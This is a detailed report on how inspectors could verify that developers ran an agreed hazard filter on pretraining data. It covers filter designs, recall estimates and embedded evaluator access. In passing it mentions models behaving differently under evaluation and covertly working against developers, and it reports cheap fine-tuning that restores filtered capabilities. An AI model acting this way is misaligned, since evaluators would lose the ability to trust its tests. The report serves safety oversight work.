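# Verifying that an agreed hazard filter screened an AI model's pretraining data

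## What an inspector would have to confirm

A developer first trains a language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code, and then gives it a shorter round of training to make it a usable assistant. Pretraining data filtering removes documents on chosen subjects from the corpus before training starts. Some of the text could help a person do great harm, so researchers have tried filtering out material on subjects such as pathogen engineering, in the hope that the finished model will lack that knowledge.

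A law, a treaty or a contract between companies might require every developer to run the same hazard filter on its pretraining data. An inspector from a state agency, an international body or an auditing firm would then have to find out whether each developer had done so. The inspector cannot read the corpus, because modern corpora hold at least hundreds of millions of documents and much of what a developer knows about its data is a trade secret.

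### The parts of a filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built and published a biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, and most of the terms used here describe its parts. The filter runs at ingestion, when the developer processes collected data and admits it to the corpus. A simple program first searches each document for words on a list and keeps the document if it contains too few of them. The remaining documents go to a hazard classifier, a small trained model that scores each one for content the filter should keep out. In this case, the score is an estimated probability. The developer removes any document that scores at or above a set threshold. "Filter" here means the whole procedure: the word list, the classifier, the threshold and the rule for acting on the score. The documents it keeps are called retained documents, and those it removes are called discarded documents.

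A filter can miss hazardous documents and remove harmless ones, and the measures of these errors are easy to confuse. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the filter removes 5,000 documents, of which 900 are hazardous. Recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, is 90%. Precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is only 18%, so most of what the developer loses is harmless. The elusion rate, the share of retained documents that are hazardous, is 100 in 995,000, or about 0.01%. This rate can be low simply because hazardous documents are rare. A filter that removed nothing from the same corpus would have an elusion rate of 0.1%. Lowering the filter's threshold for removal can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, and it usually lowers precision because the filter also removes more ordinary biology.

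An inspector can also use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing even a comma gives a different one, and with a sound hash function it is impractical to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer can commit to a file without revealing it by giving the inspector its fingerprint. When the developer later reveals the file, the inspector recomputes the fingerprint to check whether the contents have changed. If outsiders could guess the contents, the developer adds a random string before hashing so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing it and looking for a match. A matching fingerprint shows that the file is unchanged, but not that the developer committed to the right corpus.

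### Five claims in one sentence

A developer might declare only that "the agreed filter screened the corpus". That sentence contains several claims, which an inspector has to check separately because the evidence for each is in a different place.

1. The developer ran the agreed classifier, with the agreed word list and threshold. Hashes are the natural evidence. The parties lodge a commitment to the program and all its settings when they sign, and the inspector compares it with the files in use. A description in words would not be enough. *Deep Ignorance* gives the rule for sending a document on to the classifier as two or more listed terms, and soon afterwards as more than two. In a research paper that is a harmless slip, and the published code presumably settles it, but an inspector with only the prose could not tell what should happen to a document with exactly two.

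2. Every document passed through the filter. Here the inspector needs an inventory of everything the developer ingested, with a hash for each document, to match against the filter's log of verdicts. The weak point is the inventory itself, since data arrives by several routes and at several stages. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on 50 billion more in a second phase, weighted towards instructive and specialist text. In one version of their filter the word list worked alone in the first phase and the classifier joined it only in the second. An inspector who checked the first phase would have covered ten elevenths of the tokens and missed the part with the heaviest dose of specialist material.

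3. The developer obeyed the verdicts. A score removes nothing by itself. Some other piece of code has to read it and drop the document, and a bug, a manual exemption or a merge with an older copy of the data can put the document back. The evidence is a comparison between the log and the retained set, in which no document with a verdict of "remove" should turn up. Replacements need the same check. In the two-stage version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps with documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had then approved. That is a sensible way to keep up the supply of scientific text, and it also means that text entered the training data after the first round of removals.

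4. The filter catches enough. Perfect obedience leaves this claim open. Its evidence comes from people with the right expertise, who read samples of retained and discarded documents, preferably without knowing which are which, and whose judgements yield estimates of recall and precision. The agreement has to define "hazardous" and "enough" for them, and two virologists might well disagree about a textbook chapter. The parties could try to settle the matter in advance by testing the filter before they adopt it. Even then, a developer's corpus may differ from the test data, in language or in the kind of source, and the old figures might not carry over.

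5. The developer trained the model on the retained documents and on nothing else. For this the inspector must leave the filter behind and turn to the training run: which data went in and in what order, the saved copies of the model along the way, the totals of tokens and computing. Totals need some care. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* went through their reduced data slightly more than once, so that they would see as many tokens as the unfiltered model. A token count larger than the screened corpus is therefore no proof of smuggled data, provided that the records account for the repeats. Cryptographic proofs about training runs may eventually make this link firmer.

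Good evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another. A developer could run the right filter without error over one corpus, submit every hash on time, and train the model on a different corpus. The first three claims would be true of the corpus the inspector saw, but the model would still have been trained on any hazardous material in the other one.

### Compliance failures and classifier misses

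In a hypothetical case, an inspector finds two documents in the training data of a model covered by such an agreement, which sets a threshold of 0.80.

One document is a review article about a dangerous virus, full of terms from the word list. The inspector runs the agreed filter on it and gets a score of 0.93, which is high enough that it should have been removed. The developer bought a batch of scanned journals late in the year, and the job that loaded them skipped the filter. This is a compliance failure, meaning that the training data contains a document the agreed filter would have removed if it had been run correctly.

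The other document is a laboratory worker's old post on a hobby forum. Its author used in-house abbreviations throughout and never named the organism, so the post contains none of the listed words and never reaches the classifier. When the inspector reruns the agreed filter, it keeps the post, as it did for the developer. A specialist who reads the post sees at once that it meets the agreement's definition of hazardous. This is a classifier miss, or false negative, and it occurred even though the developer did everything it had promised.

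An inspector can catch the review article by re-running the agreed filter on the recorded documents and comparing the verdicts. A machine can do this, and nobody has to form an opinion about virology. Scores can shift very slightly from one computer to another, so the comparison needs some tolerance for documents right at the threshold. A re-run cannot catch the forum post, because the filter would make the same mistake again. That requires an independent judgement of the document itself. A re-run also covers only the documents that somebody recorded, so if the scanned journals appear in no inventory, the inspector will not have the review article to test.

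The review article puts the developer in breach, whereas the forum post reveals a fault in the filter that all the parties chose, which they would remedy by adopting a better one. A developer accused over hazardous text will want to call it a miss, and a suspicious rival will want to call it a breach. The inspector can settle that dispute by running a committed copy of the filter. The case is less clear if the developer knew the filter missed a certain kind of text and went looking for data of that kind, because each verdict would be correct even though the developer had violated the spirit of the agreement.

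### Why testing the finished model is not a substitute

The finished model's score on questions about dangerous biology cannot settle whether its training data was filtered, though questioning the model would be much simpler than inspecting the data. A low score could mean that the developer filtered the corpus, that it trained on everything and suppressed the knowledge afterwards, or that the test was weak. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. They found filtering only competitive with it on their tests of proxy knowledge, which is biology related to the dangerous kind but harmless in itself. A test may be weak because the questions were badly chosen, there were too few attempts, or the model behaves differently under examination. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators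 are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this last problem, evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing only the final version of a model. A high score is ambiguous too, because a filter that the developer ran correctly can still miss documents.

A tougher test, training the model further on relevant text, can help distinguish filtering from suppression. Suppressed knowledge tends to return, often within a few hundred steps, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. An inspector with access to a model's weights could run this test, and should question the developer closely if the model relearned dangerous biology almost at once. Resistance would not show which filter the developer had used, or on how much of the data, because a private filter or a corpus with little biology to begin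 with could give the same result.

### Present rules and access

No binding agreement appears to prescribe a common hazard classifier for pretraining data, so the agreed filter is hypothetical for now. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, lists filtering training data as one example of a safety mitigation. It does not specify a classifier or threshold, and developers sign it voluntarily.

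Outsiders have gained access faster than the rules have developed. On 15 October 2026 the developer Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's reasoning applies directly to filters, because the company counts training information among the things too commercially sensitive to publish. It proposes to show such things to evaluators, who then share evidence and conclusions. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), describes embedded evaluators as people who can observe a model during training and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.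 As described, that role would cover checking a filter.

An inspector might not be able to publish the evidence behind its verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed of research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Under the same terms, a filter inspection might produce a trustworthy verdict that no other party to the agreement could check, which would be awkward if those parties were rival companies or states.

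OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, it announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), these organisations may see source code, saved versions of models, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. An inspector of a filter would ask for the same materials, but the pilots have other purposes. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will examine misaligned behaviour in a large run of reinforcement learning (later training by reward), and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks working with the company's tests of model behaviour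 after pretraining, and says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Restrictions on conversations with employees might keep a data inspector from learning about gaps that an engineer would mention over lunch, such as scanned journals that skipped the filter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and quotes a critic who said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the assessors can establish it independently, though they may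 report a refusal to attest.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that assessors start with at least three areas other than pretraining data: the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

The closest precedent for the inspector's task is a small demonstration described in OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. An outside evaluator searched a private training set of over 200,000 documents for three fairly benign biological agents without being able to read it. The evaluator wrote the search program using mock data with the same structure. EleutherAI, the research group that hosted the real data, reviewed, approved and ran the code, then inspected roughly 60 flagged documents before releasing a summary. The search missed between a fifth and two fifths of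 the relevant documents, depending on the agent, but the demonstration achieved its aim of showing that such an examination is possible. However, the evaluator had to rely on EleutherAI's word about what had run. OpenMined leaves to future work a way to be confident that the evaluation took place as specified, on the promised data.

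## How hazard filters screen a pretraining corpus

### A document's path through the *Deep Ignorance* filter

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first compares each document's text with a list of 6,178 terms. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers on subjects close to bioweapons, and then to confirm that each keyword was relevant on its own. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. A random sample from the list includes "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", so a good deal of ordinary biology text will contain listed terms.

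A document goes to the classifier only if it contains enough terms from a word list. In the main phase of pretraining, 91.58% of documents had too few terms, so the filter kept them without using the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the two steps with a sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus and a reminder to cover one's cough. The first passes the word list and is kept immediately. The second is sent to the classifier because it contains the word "pathogens", and the classifier approves it.

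The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model built to analyse text rather than write it, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, so the program splits longer documents into chunks and scores each chunk separately. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the program removes the whole document. One bad page can therefore exclude a book, and a long document has more chances to fail than a short one. The rule for splitting documents is also part of the filter, because a passage might score differently if a different split changed the text around it.

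A threshold of 0.0105 is low, since a chunk meets it when the classifier gives only about a 1% probability that the chunk is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues based it on how much data they were willing to lose, choosing 0.0105 because it removed roughly 5% of the documents in the second training phase. In another version they raised the threshold to 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the second.

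Building and running the two-stage filter over both phases took about 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. About two thirds of the filter's operations went into preparing labelled examples with larger language models. Running the finished classifier over the documents that the word list had flagged took only about 0.25% as many operations as training, and an inspector would have to repeat only that step and the word search. The job is still substantial in absolute terms, since the researchers' run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The filter's share should shrink for larger models, because training a larger model takes more operations per document while filtering takes the same number.

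### Strong and weak filtering, and their effect on the model

O'Brien and colleagues used the same parts in different combinations. Their strong filter removes every document that the word list flags, without using a classifier. Their weak filter does the same in the main phase and uses the classifier only in the second phase, to keep many of the flagged documents. The 8.42% figure that people associate with *Deep Ignorance* is therefore the share of documents that the word list alone removed, about 34.5 million of 410 million.

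To measure the effect, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about harmless knowledge closely related to bioweapons work. A model can beat the 25% expected from guessing without having this knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the questions without seeing the question, so the researchers discarded those 405. They also ran a completion test, in which the model never sees the options together and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on this version too.

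| Training data | Removed in main phase | Removed in second phase | Multiple choice | Completion test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the completion test. On multiple choice they kept some of their advantage over chance, perhaps because a model can still use clues in the options. Their general scores hardly changed, which surprised O'Brien and colleagues. They later wrote that this result led them to see removing too little data as a more common concern than removing too much. How much a filter reduces a model's scientific usefulness is still disputed.

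The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training, but whether that is enough depends on whether an attacker is short of computing power or of suitable training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of undoing the safeguard at less than 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand extra steps cost an attacker very little, but they expect good training text to be scarce. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and genuinely dangerous text might be even harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

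Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking after pretraining prevented this, but no model held up when the researchers both trained it further and supplied the text. The failure is less serious because a person who can find the right abstract can also read it. But it means an inspector who tests a model with web search on will learn almost nothing about its training data.

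### Anthropic's classifier

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, took a different route at Anthropic. They scored every document with a classifier, without a word list in front of it, and looked for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six methods:

- a small language model that they trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text;
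- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they instructed with a written definition of harmful content;
- a comparison of two models' predictions, on the reasoning that a document is suspect if a model trained on hazardous text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does;
- the same comparison, with hazardous documents placed in a model's prompt instead of its training;
- fastText, a very cheap program that judges a document by its words and word pairs;
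- a count of how densely a document mentions names from a list of sensitive items.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best on test documents that the researchers had generated with a language model. It was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they chose the small trained model, which had done nearly as well. When they filtered the data with the two in sequence, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, although the combination should have been an improvement. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. This result suggests that the parties to an agreement should not choose a filter by its test score alone.

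Filtering with the small classifier at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, and those fell from 8.7 to 5.8. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the multiple-choice advantage over guessing by about 42%. The two percentages can't be used to rank the filters because the models, questions and subjects all differed. The Anthropic result is modest, though, and the model scored not far above chance even without filtering.

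The two thresholds, 0.939 and 0.0105, cannot be compared either, because each applies only to one classifier, trained on one set of examples. An agreement that specified a threshold but not the classifier would not determine which documents the filter removes.

Chen and colleagues also topped up the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. An inspector would want that pool in the inventory, since some of the final corpus came from it.

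### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing a long document because of one hazardous paragraph wastes useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related biology. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token before judging it, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They trained it to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the last word.

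Variants of the filter differ in how they handle marked tokens. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In removal, the program replaces each marked token with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives the original. In loss masking, the program leaves the text unchanged but ignores the model's errors in predicting the marked tokens. The model still uses those tokens as context for predicting later ones, but it isn't trained to produce them.

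Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the damage from filtering as a slowdown, meaning how many times less compute an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, however, models from both kinds of filtering scored close to chance, so the 7,000-fold slowdown in predicting medical text should not be read as 7,000 times less danger. For the same loss of performance in medicine, token filtering also did less harm to performance in biology, and models trained with it learned more readily to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

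The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses.

### Gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) presents selective gradient masking, a method that keeps the hazardous text in training but controls where the model stores what it learns from it. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. When the model trains on a document that a classifier has labelled as belonging to that subject, the program computes the usual adjustments (the gradients) but cancels those outside the reserved part. On some of the text known to be harmless, it switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. The model trains normally on all other text. After training, the developer sets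 the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of the knowledge stored there.

This procedure is meant to limit the damage from labelling errors. Training on an unlabelled hazardous document tends to change mainly the reserved part of the model, because related knowledge is already stored there. In a trial that treated Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught the rest of the model about as much Spanish as one million tokens would have taught an ordinary model.

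Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Gradient masking removed more biology than filtering did at any given level of general performance. Undoing the removal took 350 steps of further training, the same number as for the stricter of their two document filters, compared with 50 for a conventional method of erasing knowledge after training. Gradient masking needed 5 or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, so the method's value against real hazards is still uncertain.

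A related method avoids storing the knowledge at all. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on a filtered corpus with steps that worsened the model's predictions on the unwanted subject, again medicine. At one billion parameters, bringing the model up to the unfiltered model's level took an attacker over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did after filtering alone. A developer using such a method would presumably need a supply of the text that the filter had removed.

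### Where the verdict takes effect

If the agreed filter removes whole documents, an inspector can search the training files for anything it should have removed, and each find is a compliance failure. This test doesn't work for several newer methods. Loss masking leaves every marked token in the files, and gradient masking leaves in whole documents, which it needs in order to work. A developer could apply either method correctly and still have training files full of text on pathogen engineering.

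An agreement therefore has to state when a "hazardous" label takes effect. If it takes effect at ingestion, the rule is simple to check, but it forbids gradient masking, which may turn out to be the better safeguard. If it takes effect at the training step, the agreement lets flagged text remain in the files, and the inspector has to examine the training program instead. A single setting might turn a loss mask off, and the files and their hashes would be the same either way. The inspector would need to know which setting was in force throughout the run, including after each crash and restart.

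With gradient masking, the model still has the unwanted knowledge until the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the agreement should also settle in advance whether the developer may keep a copy from before that step, and under what security. Shilov and colleagues present having both versions as a benefit, because one training run yields a knowledgeable model for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and a safer one for everyone else. The parties might agree, or they might decide that the knowledgeable copy is exactly what they wanted to prevent. Anyone with access to the weights can easily confirm that the reserved parameters were set to zero, so long as no later training has changed them.

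### Excluding species from biological sequence models

Some models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. They learn to predict the next letter of a genome or a hidden part of a protein, and biologists use them to estimate the effects of mutations or design new molecules. *Deep Ignorance*'s word list would be useless on sequences, so developers exclude them by the organism they came from, as recorded in public databases.

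The best-known case is Evo 2, a DNA model described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), which its developers trained on about 9 trillion base pairs. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, instead describes the excluded viruses as those that can infect human cells. The difference would matter to an inspector because many viruses infect plants or insects but not people. An agreement would have to list the excluded groups by their database identifiers.

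Maiwald and colleagues show how much such choices can vary. They defined six nested sets of viral proteins. The widest includes all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, and the narrowest covers a single type of virus. They trained matched protein models, of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without the wider exclusions. Filtering worked selectively, and it worked better in larger models. Scaling up an unfiltered model improved its predictions of how mutations affect proteins. The models trained without viral proteins got 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and for some other families the filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one. Excluding a virus from the data therefore does not guarantee that the model will be bad at predicting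 it.

Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars, even in the largest model. Much of the excluded material is in public databases, so O'Brien and colleagues' hope that suitable data would be hard to get applies less here.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 model using BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. They trained the model further on relatives of a virus and tested it on the virus itself. When the relatives belonged to the same genus, a grouping narrower than a family, 50 training steps and less than an hour on one H100 were enough to bring its predictions to the level it showed on harmless sequences from its original training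 data. When the relatives came from other genera, the same approach mostly failed. In one family 1,000 steps brought a partial improvement, and in another 2,000 steps brought almost none. Excluding one species while keeping its near relatives therefore achieves little, but excluding a whole family makes the capability at least somewhat harder to restore.

Wei and colleagues found a second weakness that could be exploited without retraining the model. They fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity and could predict the effects of mutations about as well as they could with ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. They concluded that the model contained useful signals despite the filtering. The comparison is loose, because ESM-2 is a different kind of model and an unfiltered Evo 2 might have done much better than both. Filtering did make a difference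 in the matched pairs of models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, which are firmer evidence.

In a summary for general readers in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised today. The predictions had a correlation of only around 0.2 with laboratory measurements of mutations, and the researchers had data on disease severity for just one type of virus.

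Exclusion by organism makes compliance easier to check because the rule involves no probability score. Two people who apply the same list to the same release of the same database should get identical results. But the rule depends on accurate labels. If a depositor filed a viral sequence under the animal it came from, the rule will keep that sequence every time it is run. Removing close relatives by similarity, as in Maiwald and colleagues' widest set, should catch some of these cases.

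### Records to request for each kind of filter

An inspector could use the records in this table to reconstruct what a filter did. In every case, the inspector would also need the inventory of ingested data and the hashes of the program and its settings.

| Kind of filter | Where the verdict takes effect | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | Ingestion | The list; the rule for counting matches, including plurals and spelling variants; the number of matches in each document |
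| Word list, then classifier | Ingestion | All of the above; the classifier's weights; the rule for cutting documents into chunks; the score of every chunk; the source of any replacement documents |
| Classifier on every document | Ingestion | The classifier's weights; the written definition of harm and the labelled examples behind it; the score of every document; the full pool from which the developer topped up the data |
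| Token removal | Preparation of the training text | The label of every token; matching samples of the text before and after; the total number of tokens replaced |
| Loss masking | Each training step | The label of every token; the training program; its settings at the start and after each restart |
| Gradient masking | Each training step, then the final zeroing | The label of every document; the list of reserved parameters; saved models from before and after the zeroing; a log of who can use the earlier one |
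| Exclusion by organism | Assembly of the dataset | The identifiers of the excluded groups; the database release; the similarity cut-off; the database number of every retained sequence |

Token labels are the largest records, since a corpus of 500 billion tokens needs 500 billion labels. An inspector could take a hash of the label file and look only at samples. The records for gradient masking are smaller but more sensitive, because they include a working model that still has the hazardous knowledge.

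### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford state that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those companies publish far less detail than the table includes. O'Brien and colleagues looked at frontier developers' public statements about filtering and found none that gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result.

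A developer's public statements may not show how its filter treated flagged documents, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download. As quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model's documentation that it had reused an existing filter to screen the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The company's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) refers to "downsampling" biology-related data, which normally means keeping less of it, not removing it all. An outsider cannot tell from these two descriptions whether the filter removed every flagged document or only some of them. The filtering also had no visible effect on biology test results. The researchers had expected o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same downsampling, to do better on these tests, but gpt-oss performed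 in line with the trend.

Anthropic has been more open about its method. Even so, Chen and colleagues describe the model they trained only as medium-sized and the classifier only as much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their post reports an experiment and does not establish which of Anthropic's released models, if any, were trained on filtered data.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists pretraining data filtering for "harmful content" as part of the model's safety work. It names two categories, personal data and sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable material. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work, and its description of the filter does not mention biology. A survey that asked developers only whether they filter their data for safety would still count Beam as a yes.

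Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and worry about copyright. Confidential inspection could ease the concern about competition, but it might worsen the one about copyright, because the complete inventory an inspector needs would also list every copyrighted work the developer used.

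## Recall and false negatives

Unlike the companies whose statements they reviewed, O'Brien and colleagues published test results for their own filter. Their word list caught 98% of the documents it should have caught. Recall depends on the test documents, and the same filter may do far worse on a different set, so negotiators should not treat 98% as a fixed property of the word list when drafting an agreement.

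### Where the 98% comes from

O'Brien and colleagues needed documents whose correct labels were already known. They took them from a collection of PubMed papers assembled by the makers of the WMDP questions. PubMed is a database of biomedical research, and the collection had 24,453 papers on subjects close to bioweapons and 66,360 on general biology. The first group are the target documents, which a filter should remove, and the researchers set aside 2,444 of them for testing. They worried that papers alone were too narrow, so they had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, produce three rewrites of each, in the form of lecture transcripts, exams and articles. For a second test set, they added web pages that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had labelled.

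| Test set | Target documents | Other documents | Recall of the word list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
| Papers, rewrites and web pages | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

Both sets are mostly papers because experts had already sorted papers, while nobody had sorted web pages. The word list also came from other papers in the same collection. The first test therefore checks whether the vocabulary of one batch of virology papers appears in another batch, and it would be surprising if it did not. The rewrites are a slightly harder test, but a language model that turns a paper into a lecture will probably keep most of its technical terms, which a real lecturer might not do.

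The web pages provide no evidence about recall. The researchers gave Llama only pages that the word list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The arithmetic confirms this. A recall of 98.02% on 9,782 documents and a recall of 98.21% on 10,809 both mean about 194 misses. The second figure is higher only because the researchers added 1,027 target documents that the list was certain to catch. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably removing the vast majority of target documents. That conclusion is well supported for papers, but their test leaves recall unknown for web pages, which made up the whole of the main training phase.

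The flagged pages do show what the list removes by mistake, so they can be used to estimate precision. Llama classified 1,027 of the 7,664 web pages in the test set, about 13%, as target documents. Including the web pages lowered precision from 58% to 44%, although the word list had not changed.

The figures of 44% precision and 98% recall describe the word list alone, on the second test set. Shilov and colleagues cite them without that test set, as the performance of the "hazardous biology classifier" in *Deep Ignorance*. The classifier checks only the documents that the list flags, so the two together cannot have higher recall than the list alone. If the list caught 98% of some kind of document and the classifier then approved 5% of those by mistake, their combined recall would be about 93%.

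### A better test score and a worse filter

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests answered WMDP questions, and its answers served as the harmful documents. For the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam-style test. The researchers scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

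F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 reaches 1 only if precision and recall are both perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a prompt, scored 0.96, and the small trained classifier scored 0.94. An F1 of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92% to 100%, and an F1 of 0.94 with any recall from 89% to 100%, so the classifier may have missed fewer harmful documents despite its lower score.

The higher-scoring classifier nevertheless made the filter worse when the researchers added it as a second stage. They attribute this to differences between real and synthetic documents, which is plausible because an answer to an exam question states its subject plainly and stays on it, while a web page may contain one relevant paragraph in a long thread about something else. They also suggest that a model can learn the nuances of the definition of harm more easily from labelled examples than from a prompt. Two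 other factors may have contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judging text that a version of itself had written, which could have inflated its score. And if the second stage reviewed only the documents that the first had flagged, it could lower recall but not raise it. Scoring both classifiers on real web pages labelled by experts would help to separate these explanations.

The team read samples of the documents the chosen filter had flagged and found the harmful material they were looking for. This suggests good precision, but reading these samples cannot reveal harmful documents the filter missed, because they included only flagged documents.

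An audit described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) had the same limit. The project used a classifier to find harmful documents and attach written reflections to them instead of removing them. The researchers had 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe labelled again, and only 2.7% were severe, while 61% were benign. The false alarms included search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. The researchers sampled only documents at or above the harm threshold, so they could measure false alarms but not the harmful documents the classifier had scored below it. A classifier with this many false alarms could still miss most of the severe documents.

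A test can also miss a filter's errors if the same classifier labels the test documents. Glarou and Jaggi used one document classifier both to filter their training data and to sort some of their test documents into medical and general ones, and they warn that the filtering and the sorting may share the same errors. They added outside collections, such as PubMed, partly for that reason.

### How many documents a filter might miss

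A recall of 98% sounds close to complete, but in a large corpus the remaining 2% can be a lot of text. The main training phase in *Deep Ignorance* drew on 409,935,485 documents, of which the strong filter discarded 8.42%, or about 34.5 million. Nobody has counted how many of those were truly hazardous. Assume, purely for illustration, that one in 20 was. The filter then removed about 1.73 million hazardous documents, and the number it missed follows from its recall:

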